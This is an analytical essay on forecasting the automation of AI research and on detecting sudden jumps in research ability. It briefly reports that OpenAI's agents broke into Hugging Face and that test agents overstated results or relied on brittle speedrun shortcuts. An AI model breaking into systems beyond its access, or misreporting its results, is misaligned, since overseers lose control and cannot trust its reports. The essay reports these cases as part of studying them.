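In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic answered the objection much as Clark did. It wrote that AI is "rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments" and that Claude excels at the incremental work between paradigm shifts. It described setting the direction of research as a "single-digit fraction of work". Clark co-wrote the essay, so its argument is not independent of his own forecast.

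Anthropic claims that decisions about what to pursue are a small part of the work, and it reports that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* misstates this claim, saying that humans are responsible for only a "single-digit" percentage of directional decisions. That would mean Claude already makes more than nine in ten of them.

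Anthropic supports its claims about the rest of the work with internal figures. It regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. In a March survey of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

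OpenAI's best-known example is from July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model. Post-training shapes a model's skills and behavior after it has learned from a large body of data. A researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt, and Sol found suitable settings, chose the chips, started the training script and checked that it was running. The Decoder later added a clarification from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that most of the setup already existed from Sol's own post-training and Sol had adapted it to Luna. He thought this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

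This was useful engineering, but it is weak evidence about insight because earlier work had supplied the training recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. That figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full day to it. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed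 at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six categories of research tasks: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. High-level planning made up a "minimal fraction" of the text the agents produced. This doesn't show who did the planning, since a decision that redirects a month of work may take only one sentence to write. But OpenAI states separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

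Outsiders can test a released model on their own research tasks, as Prime Intellect and Epoch AI have done, but they can't inspect the sessions behind the 3.1 figure, the tasks in OpenAI's internal self-improvement test, or everything people typed while an agent was working. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI met its intern goal by OpenAI's own metrics. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its employees' most open-ended coding tasks in May, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Either company could make its figures more credible by letting an independent group grade a random sample of sessions, including the failures.

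### Forecasts and their dates

Researchers' earlier predictions offer some guide to how well people can forecast the automation of AI research. The eight researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) all expected automation over the next five years to center on writing and debugging code, not on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. The two most optimistic thought that agents would carry out experiments from descriptions in ordinary language within that time. One of the others considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

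So far, the researchers have been right about the order of automation, but most expected it to go more slowly. In 2026, two years into the five-year period, the agents in the shadow evaluations received only a research question, then designed and ran hundreds of experiments.

The newer forecasts cover different events. Clark wrote in May 2026 that there was "a likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor on its own. He expected a demonstration on a model behind the frontier within a year or two. OpenAI reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from a September 29 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Clark describes Google DeepMind as the most cautious of the three companies and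 quotes its view that automation of alignment research "should be done when feasible", which sets no date.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses first on the "Automated Coder" milestone, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the next update, another of the group's forecasters gave a 60% chance of reaching it by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

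| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | One forecaster: 60% by January 2030 |

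OpenAI could meet its target even if people still chose every research question, and a system could qualify as an Automated Coder without any research taste. Of these forecasts, only Clark's requires AI to supply whatever insight the research needs.

Kokotajlo's coding forecast depends little on insight, since his calculation includes no term for choosing questions or having ideas. He estimates that AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. He assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity is now 1 and has to reach 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

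The AI Futures forecasts now also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible. Companies may choose to go slower. For example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### How much the remaining human work slows research

Anthropic argues that AI could keep accelerating research even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person would direct much more work. The possible gain depends on how much of the work resists automation. If that share is f, and AI makes the rest go s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

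speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much a computer program gains from extra processors, also applies to partly automated projects. Suppose that 10% of a project can't be automated and the rest becomes 20 times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 10 days of human work and 4.5 days of automated work, which makes it 6.9 times as fast. However fast the automated work becomes, the whole project can't become more than 10 times as fast.

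| Share that resists automation | Speedup if the rest is 20 times faster | Speedup if the rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

Anthropic's "single-digit fraction" could be anything from 1% to 9%, which puts the upper limit on the overall speedup between 100 and about 11 times. The difference matters little while the automated work is only a few times faster, but it matters a great deal once that work is nearly instant.

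The formula treats the human share as fixed, but it may change as automation speeds up. Anthropic found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so review, which had taken little time, became a bottleneck. Its employees also had far more new ideas and projects than they could pursue. Choosing among 100 finished experiments takes longer than choosing among 10, so faster automation could increase the time people spend on judgment. But AI could also reduce that time by summarizing results and discarding obvious failures.

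The share of the work that is hard to automate also includes waiting. If a training run takes three weeks, a faster programmer doesn't shorten it. Companies already keep their chips busy, so to run more experiments, AI systems must find ones that use less computing power or take computing power from other work.

### Research taste in the AI Futures model

Amdahl's law describes how quickly researchers get through a given set of experiments, but better judgment can also reduce the number they need. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) represents this with a number for research taste, which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In simplified form:

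research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In the model, doubling taste, or skill at choosing experiments, has the same effect as doubling throughput. Throughput depends on coding labor and the computing power available for experiments. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and in the December 2025 version the best has a taste of about 3.7. AI research counts as fully automated in the model once AI can do all the coding and matches the best researcher at choosing experiments.

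After that, AI systems improve their own taste, which raises a further question. Better taste speeds up research, and research produces AI with better taste, but new improvements also become harder to find. If nothing except taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and m measures how quickly taste rises as AI systems become more capable. In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2. This means each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and progress from taste alone gradually slows. In 38% of the simulations, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, which the forecasters call a "taste-only singularity". With β at its median, raising m by only about 27% from its median would bring b below 1.

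There is little direct evidence for m. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. Tests such as *TastyBench*, which asks models to predict citations, don't measure how much more a researcher gets from each experiment, which is the quantity the forecasting model uses. In the later update, one forecaster raised by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI taste improves, based on early results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable results.

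Those results may be weak evidence about tasks without a score, on which Opus 5.0 seemed to do worse in TasteVal. If AI gets better at choosing experiments but not at choosing questions, a single number for taste will make full automation look closer than it is.

The model also extends taste far beyond the human range. It defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If taste keeps multiplying at the same rate and upper limits are ignored, this researcher would have a taste of 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51. Nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist.

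The model doesn't represent ideas that AI can't reach at all. The forecasters allow for such possibilities by adjusting the results afterward. One of them, Eli, moved his dates later, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of data. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. The two he takes seriously concern learning continuously after training and learning from little data. But he expects the necessary paradigm shifts to come soon after automation speeds up research. This reasoning works if faster coding and testing help people find the new paradigm, but it is circular if the shift depends on an ability that AI lacks and that people exercise no faster than before.

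### When cheap testing can replace good judgment

Extra experiments can make up for poor taste if there are enough of them. Suppose that 1 in 100 human ideas works, and 1 in 1,000 AI ideas. On average, people need 100 experiments per success and AI needs 1,000, so AI has to run ten times as many experiments to get the same number of successes.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on what each test costs. Suppose also that a person's idea costs $1,000 in working time and an AI's idea costs $10. The average cost per success is then:

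| Cost of each test | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $101,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| $10,000 | $1.1 million | $10 million |

With these invented figures, AI produces successes more cheaply as long as a test costs less than $100. It can then make up for poor taste by running more tests, as the agents did when they tried about 150 methods for each alignment failure. When a test costs $10,000, poor taste makes each success about nine times as expensive. The supply of chips is also a limit. If all the available chips are already in use, ten times as many experiments take ten times as long.

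Researchers can reduce the cost by screening ideas in small models first. Suppose a $10 screening test keeps every idea that works and rejects 99% of those that don't. About 11 of 1,000 AI ideas and 2 of 100 human ideas would go on to the $10,000 test. The cost per success would fall to about $130,000 for AI and $121,000 for people, so the AI's poorer taste in ideas would add little to the cost.

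Such a screen works only if results in small models predict results in large ones, and it might reject an idea like the transformer. The objection is therefore most plausible for ideas whose value shows only in large-scale tests.

A low hit rate also creates more false successes for each real one. Suppose 5% of failed ideas appear to work by luck. If humans need 100 ideas to get one real success and an AI needs 1,000, the humans would also get about 5 false successes and the AI about 50. Someone must then repeat the tests to find the real success.

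If AI's hit rate for some kind of idea is zero, no number of tests will help. The fourth premise of the objection, that search cannot replace insight, amounts to the claim that the hit rate for the most important ideas is zero, or so low that running enough tests would be infeasible.

### Three assumptions about insight

Forecasters can assume that insight is unnecessary, that AI can replace it at a price, or that it is indispensable. Each assumption has different consequences for the date and the speed of automation:

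| Assumption | When AI research becomes fully automated | How fast it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Insight is unnecessary | When AI can reliably do the engineering, run experiments and interpret them | Computing power and waiting for results set the limit |
| AI can replace insight at a price | Earlier in areas with cheap tests, later in areas with expensive ones | Slower than with good taste, but faster as computing power grows |
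| Insight is indispensable | After a breakthrough that nobody can date | Until then, the human share of the work sets the limit |

Clark comes closest to assuming that insight is unnecessary. He thinks that even fairly uncreative AI systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than if they had new insights. On this view, a lack of insight would slow automated research much more than it would delay its start.

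If AI can make up for a lack of insight by running more experiments, the delay may be short. The computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If AI needed ten times as many experiments, and the computing power available for them grew at that same rate, it would take about 17 months to reach the tenfold increase. The delay would be longer if the best ideas took more and more computing power to test.

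If AI research requires insight that current systems lack, full automation has to wait for a breakthrough, but partial automation could bring that breakthrough sooner. Suppose people would need another 20 years to find the missing idea at their old pace, and AI makes their projects 6.9 times as fast. The wait would fall to about three years if breakthroughs come in proportion to the number of projects people finish, but it could stay near 20 if they depend on how long someone has thought about a problem. In one scenario in Anthropic's essay, scaling can't produce the judgment of a great researcher, and progress requires a breakthrough, something like a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely.

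Clark's 60% forecast for full automation by the end of 2028 leaves at most a 40% chance that insight is indispensable and the breakthrough won't come by then. To agree with Clark, someone who puts that chance at 25% would have to think full automation by then is 80% likely in all other cases. Someone who puts it at 40% would have to think automation is certain in those cases.

### Whether AI has automated only the easy tasks

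All of these forecasts, including Clark's, draw on recent progress, and a skeptic can reply that AI has so far automated only the easy tasks. In a job with 60 tasks, for example, AI might take over ten each year, starting with the easiest. After five years, a straight-line extrapolation would predict full automation in the sixth. But if the last ten tasks all need a kind of judgment that the first fifty didn't, the trend provides no evidence about when AI will be able to do them.

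Epoch AI designed its 2026 task list partly to counter forecasters' tendency to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. The list breaks down tasks that involve taste in especially fine detail, because people disagree about them. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. An average of the list's 0-to-5 automation ratings could still mislead. If AI scored 5 on 55 tasks and 2 on the other five, the average would be 4.75, yet people would still be doing most of the work on those five. The list could also lead forecasters to underestimate automation, because it describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos for one another, and might make progress in ways that the list leaves out.

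Anthropic replies that research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It tested this on 129 research sessions in which an employee had taken an unhelpful detour. Anthropic gave Claude models the work up to the detour and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

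This is an improvement in a skill that research depends on, but the sessions favored the AI because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. In 127 other cases where the person's move was strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. If researchers make a strong move four times out of five, the two results imply that the April model would suggest a better move about 29% of the time. The test was also limited to next steps within a project that a person had already chosen.

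The skeptic's argument has a weakness too, because people tend to decide which tasks were easy after AI has done them. In 2024, before the recent progress, participants in Owen's interviews named five obstacles to automating AI research: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. The mathematical proofs of 2026 required deep reasoning, and at least some of them contained new ideas. AI has therefore overcome two difficult obstacles on that list in at least one field.

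Open-ended planning and reliability have proved harder, and agents struggled with both in the shadow evaluations. Both companies also report that people still choose the goals. A forecast of full automation based on trends in coding or mathematics therefore needs a separate estimate of when AI can plan open-ended research and judge its own results.

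## How a sudden gain in research ability could be detected

AI systems could gain the research abilities they lack either gradually, over several generations of models, or all at once. Forecasts that extend earlier trends would miss a sudden gain, so forecasters need a way to notice one early. They also need to know whether a jump in a score reflects a real change in ability.

### Measuring a jump in years

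A discontinuity is a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases from the history of technology, measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived:

discontinuity = (new score − score the trend predicted) / usual rise per year

Suppose the best score on some measure has been rising by 10 points a year and would reach 110 this month on that trend. If a new model scores 140, it is 30 points above the trend, which equals three years of progress at the earlier rate.

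AI Impacts counts a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It examined 38 trends, most of them chosen because they seemed likely to contain such jumps, and found them in 20. It found none in the two AI trends, which were chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with. Ten years is too high a threshold for detecting a change in AI research, where even a three-year jump would upset most forecasts.

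The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had already been rising. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore separates jumps that clearly depart from a well-established trend from those that could reflect sparse or messy data. It also generally requires two fast results in a row before assuming that a faster trend has begun, because a single high score could be a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old pace.

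### When the score jumps but the skill does not

A score can jump while the skill beneath it improves smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task only 12% of the time:

0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If an agent's reliability per step rises to 97%, it will complete a 20-step task 54% of the time. Someone who saw only the completion rate might conclude that the agent had acquired a new ability, when it had just become less error-prone.

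In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, small language models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities "emergent". In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, performance improved smoothly with model size.

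Their reply doesn't explain every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their general prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A jump in completed tasks can also matter a lot in practice, whatever caused it. A company that wants finished research projects gets more than four times as many when the completion rate rises from 12% to 54%. Measuring each step gives earlier warning of such a jump.

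Whole benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, represent a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They estimate that the capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year. If α is 6, an ordinary year of progress can raise the score from 16% to 84%. If α is 2, the same progress raises it from 37% to 63%. The same gain in capability would therefore look like a breakthrough on the first benchmark and steady improvement on the second.

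### Abrupt changes inside networks

Some networks change abruptly. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In one case, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million steps to do equally well on examples it hadn't seen. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

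Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out what happens inside such a network. Their network first memorized the examples, then gradually built a general method for adding the numbers, based on waves. Its answers to new examples improved suddenly only near the end, when it discarded what it had memorized. The network was therefore making steady progress while its score stayed flat, much as a person solving a puzzle might make progress while their warmth ratings stay flat. Nanda and colleagues could measure that progress directly only after they had identified the method, and nobody has a comparable measure for research ability.

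In a 2024 paper, Anika Löwe and colleagues gave people and very simple networks the same kind of task as in the N2 sleep experiment, where the color of moving dots starts to reveal the correct button. Some of the networks, like some of the people, ignored color for a long time and then abruptly began to use it. The networks learned only by small adjustments to their weights. The switches depended on random noise in those adjustments and on a mechanism that suppressed inputs a network wasn't using, which let the network learn about color without acting on it. A sudden change of strategy, in a machine or a person, is therefore not evidence of a special process.

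Reasoning models sometimes write that they have had a sudden insight. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to a model that interrupted its working with "Wait, wait" and wrote that it had reached an aha moment. Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro analyzed more than a million records of models' reasoning to test whether changes of approach partway through a problem matter. They reported in January 2026 that these changes were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom made the answer more accurate. Prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain did help. People's aha experiences are a poor guide to which of their ideas will last, and counting a model's "aha" statements would likewise be a poor way to detect a gain in ability.

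### Trends in general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method like that of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Its trend line predicted a top score of about 166 for October 1, 2026, with a 90% range of 163 to 172 for the next record. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on trend. A score of 172 would have been about five months ahead of the trend, so the index can't reliably detect a single jump smaller than that.

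The arrival of reasoning models shows how detection might work. Before them, the top score on the index had been rising by about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored about 4 points above that trend, which was still inside the 90% range. Three months later, o1 scored more than 8 points above the trend, which was well outside the range and more than a year of progress at the old rate. Confirming the jump on the index would have taken this second model. Even that overstates how well the index would have worked at the time, because Epoch AI drew the trend line and range afterward, using some models that didn't yet exist.

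Ho and colleagues tested detection more formally with simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled its pace. Their method usually detected the doubling within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If the pace really doubled in 10% of the periods checked, and the method caught 90% of those cases, only about one in five reported accelerations would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate.

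On real data, the same method estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of the preset twofold threshold. It placed the change in spring 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. If those models caused the acceleration, the estimated date was about half a year too early.

A general index can also miss a gain in one field, or make it look broader than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index for mathematics, but its 164 for software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. A high index score doesn't guarantee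 success at real work either. The two top-scoring models were among those that failed Epoch AI's tests on its own employees' tasks, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Trends in task length

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. If a new model quadrupled the horizon at once, it would be two doublings, or 14 months, ahead of the trend. If the doubling time is now four months, the same jump would put the model only eight months ahead.

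Task length is easier to interpret than an index score, but a long task isn't necessarily open-ended. Epoch AI points out that tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear test of success. An AI system could become much better at choosing research questions without becoming able to complete longer programming tasks, and its time horizon would then stay the same.

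### METR's expenditure horizon

METR plots how much an agent improves a result as spending increases, and how much people would improve it for the same money. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. They usually cross because agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then stall.

For the human curve on the timed nanoGPT speedrun, METR based its figure of $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time on two estimates of effort. The contestants it interviewed had spent about 142 hours on six records that cut the time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate effort from the code changes for all the records. This gave 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model had underestimated the interviewed contestants' effort. METR then valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded up.

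For the other curve, each agent started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and chips. METR then retested the agents' claimed improvements, because luck had inflated many of them. The curve for Claude Opus 4.8 crossed the human curve at about $3,300. Spending that much on either Claude or human researchers would have cut the training time by roughly 1.3%.

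The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Cost of a 1% improvement by people | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the ranking of the two models changes in the first row, so the measure is more useful for comparing successive models under one fixed assumption than for deciding whether a particular agent is worth its price.

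The clearest sign would be an agent that found improvements more cheaply than people at every budget. Its curve would never cross the human one, so the horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research work, many definitions would count that research as automated. If it happened on the speedrun alone, it would show only that agents had become better than people at one well-defined kind of optimization.

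### Measures inside companies

Agents might do well on public tests and still contribute little to real research, or the reverse. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March, most of which companies would have to collect themselves. Some are tests or measures of safety and oversight. Five that could reveal a change in how research gets done are:

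| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on forming hypotheses, more on directing and checking AI | The company has changed its priorities |
| AI's part in major decisions | People adopt AI recommendations with little change | Researchers misjudge or understate AI's influence |
| How the company uses its computing power | Internal agents use a growing share | Demand from customers has changed |
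| Computing power as a share of research spending | The share rises as AI replaces human labor | Chips cost more, or training runs are larger |
| Computation needed for a given performance | It falls faster than before | Better data or larger training runs made the difference |

Two of these metrics could provide direct evidence of whether AI is supplying ideas. If researchers regularly chose among research plans that AI had written, and spent little time forming hypotheses themselves, AI would be supplying ideas that people thought worth pursuing. The other metrics could change in the same way even if AI only wrote code faster.

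Chan and colleagues warn that many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened. The metrics could also miss the most important step. Suppose AI can do 59 of the 60 tasks in a research job, and people still have to choose the direction. When AI learns to do that too, the share of automated tasks rises only from 98% to 100%, but progress could become much faster because research no longer has to wait for people. Headcount could also mislead, because researchers may become more valuable until the last bottleneck disappears, and companies might hire more of them.

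Companies also have reasons to distort the figures, for example if they fear that evidence of rapid automation would lead to regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations could check the figures, and that governments could receive the most sensitive ones in confidence or as industry-wide totals.

### Repeating unseen-idea tests

Unseen-idea tests such as InnovationEval come closest to measuring the ability in question. To detect a sudden gain, researchers would have to repeat them on each new model with the same budget and tools. Published discoveries soon enter the training data of later models, so researchers would need new ones each time, and these may be easier or harder than the old ones. They could reduce this problem by also testing the previous model on each new discovery, so that they always compare two models on the same task.

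| Detector | What it measures | How early it could warn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | Performance across many benchmarks | Two or three months after a change in pace, in simulations | Frequent false alarms; mostly scored tasks |
| Time horizon | Length of task that AI completes half the time | As soon as a model has been tested, if the jump is large | Long tasks may need no judgment about goals |
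| Expenditure horizon | The budget up to which agents improve a result more than people | After a run of several days and repeated checks | Human costs are uncertain; large, rare ideas are hard to price |
| Company metrics | How AI is used in actual research | Often only after the work has changed | Companies control the data; a small change can be important |
| Unseen-idea tests | Ability to match a new human discovery | On the first model that has the ability | Few discoveries, each costly to test |

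The index and the time horizon are best for noticing a change, because testers can apply them to every model at moderate cost. Unseen-idea tests are better for identifying what changed. It would make sense to keep a reserve of unpublished discoveries for these tests and use several whenever the index or the time horizon departs from its trend.

### Five sources of error

The first danger in testing for such a gain is that the model already knows the answer. METR originally started some agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" that people had found later. Without that remark, its progress might have looked like discovery. GPT-5.5 used changes that closely resembled later records without mentioning any source, and METR could not easily tell whether it had remembered or invented them. METR then moved the starting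 point to March 2026 and confirmed that none of the models could describe later records.

Random variation is another problem, especially when testers keep only the best of many results, as the experiments behind the Resolution Hypothesis showed. It also slows detection. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method took about four times as long to detect an acceleration when the noise was raised from half to four times its normal level. The size of the acceleration made little difference by comparison.

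Agents may also overstate their results, as the models in InnovationEval did when they played down their repeated runs. Even an improvement that survives retesting can be less useful than it seems. Opus 4.8 saved time on the speedrun partly by stopping training as soon as the model being trained first reached the target error, and GPT-5.5 did so partly by switching off part of the training just before that point. The contest's maintainer considered these changes too brittle to accept. He estimated that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would merge.

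With few test cases, luck alone can produce an apparent breakthrough. Suppose an old model matches 2 of 10 human discoveries and a new one matches 5. If the two models were equally capable, the new one would still get at least five of the seven successes about 17% of the time. If they instead matched 8 and 20 of 40 discoveries, the chance of a split at least that favorable to the new model would be less than 1%.

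Finally, outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, and outside testers then took three months to confirm a jump, their report would come nine months after the company started using the model. By then, the model might have helped to build its successor. Companies can look for jumps earlier. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index with about 300 models and compares the slope of the trend before and after a chosen model. California requires large AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, as Chan and colleagues note, but these descriptions would not necessarily reveal a jump in research ability.

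### Telling new ideas from better engineering

Suppose that several detectors agree and a new model really is much better at research. It might have better ideas, or it might only be better at carrying them out. Testers could separate the two by running each unseen-idea test both with and without the human paper. These invented figures give the share of the human improvement that each model achieves:

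| Model | Without the paper | With the paper | First score divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15% | 50% | 0.3 |
| New model with better engineering | 27% | 90% | 0.3 |
| New model with better ideas | 45% | 50% | 0.9 |

Both new models do better without the paper, but only the last one closes most of the gap between finding an idea and implementing it.

This comparison isn't conclusive, because an agent that tests its ideas more carefully will find more good ones even if its ideas are no better. To rule this out, the same group of people could implement and test equal numbers of ideas from the old and new models, without knowing which model produced each idea. If 1 in 20 of the new model's ideas worked, compared with 1 in 100 of the old model's, better engineering by the new model could not be the reason.

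To tell whether the ideas themselves had improved, testers would have to draw them at random for this test from everything the models proposed. If they took only each model's favorites, the new model might do better because its research taste had improved. Testers would also have to check that the successful ideas were new, since a model could raise its hit rate by proposing known methods.

A sudden gain could also show in where agents get their ideas. METR estimates that people need about eight times as much effort to speed up the speedrun by 1% with a method they invent as with one they copy. One contestant told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." It would suggest that this bottleneck had eased if agents moved from tuning settings to inventing methods that the maintainer found useful in other models, without spending much more per improvement.

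A new ability to generate ideas would also be easier to recognize if unseen-idea scores jumped while scores for coding and running experiments rose at their usual pace, because better engineering would then be an unlikely explanation. A jump in all the scores at once would be harder to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns that a single strong result may come from an unusually large increase in training computation that a company can't sustain. Testers would therefore need to see the same pattern in later models and with different discoveries.

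AI companies are in the best position to run these tests because they have unreleased models and unpublished research methods. If a company kept some of those methods out of its training data, it could use them as unseen ideas to test every new model, without waiting for outside researchers to make another discovery.
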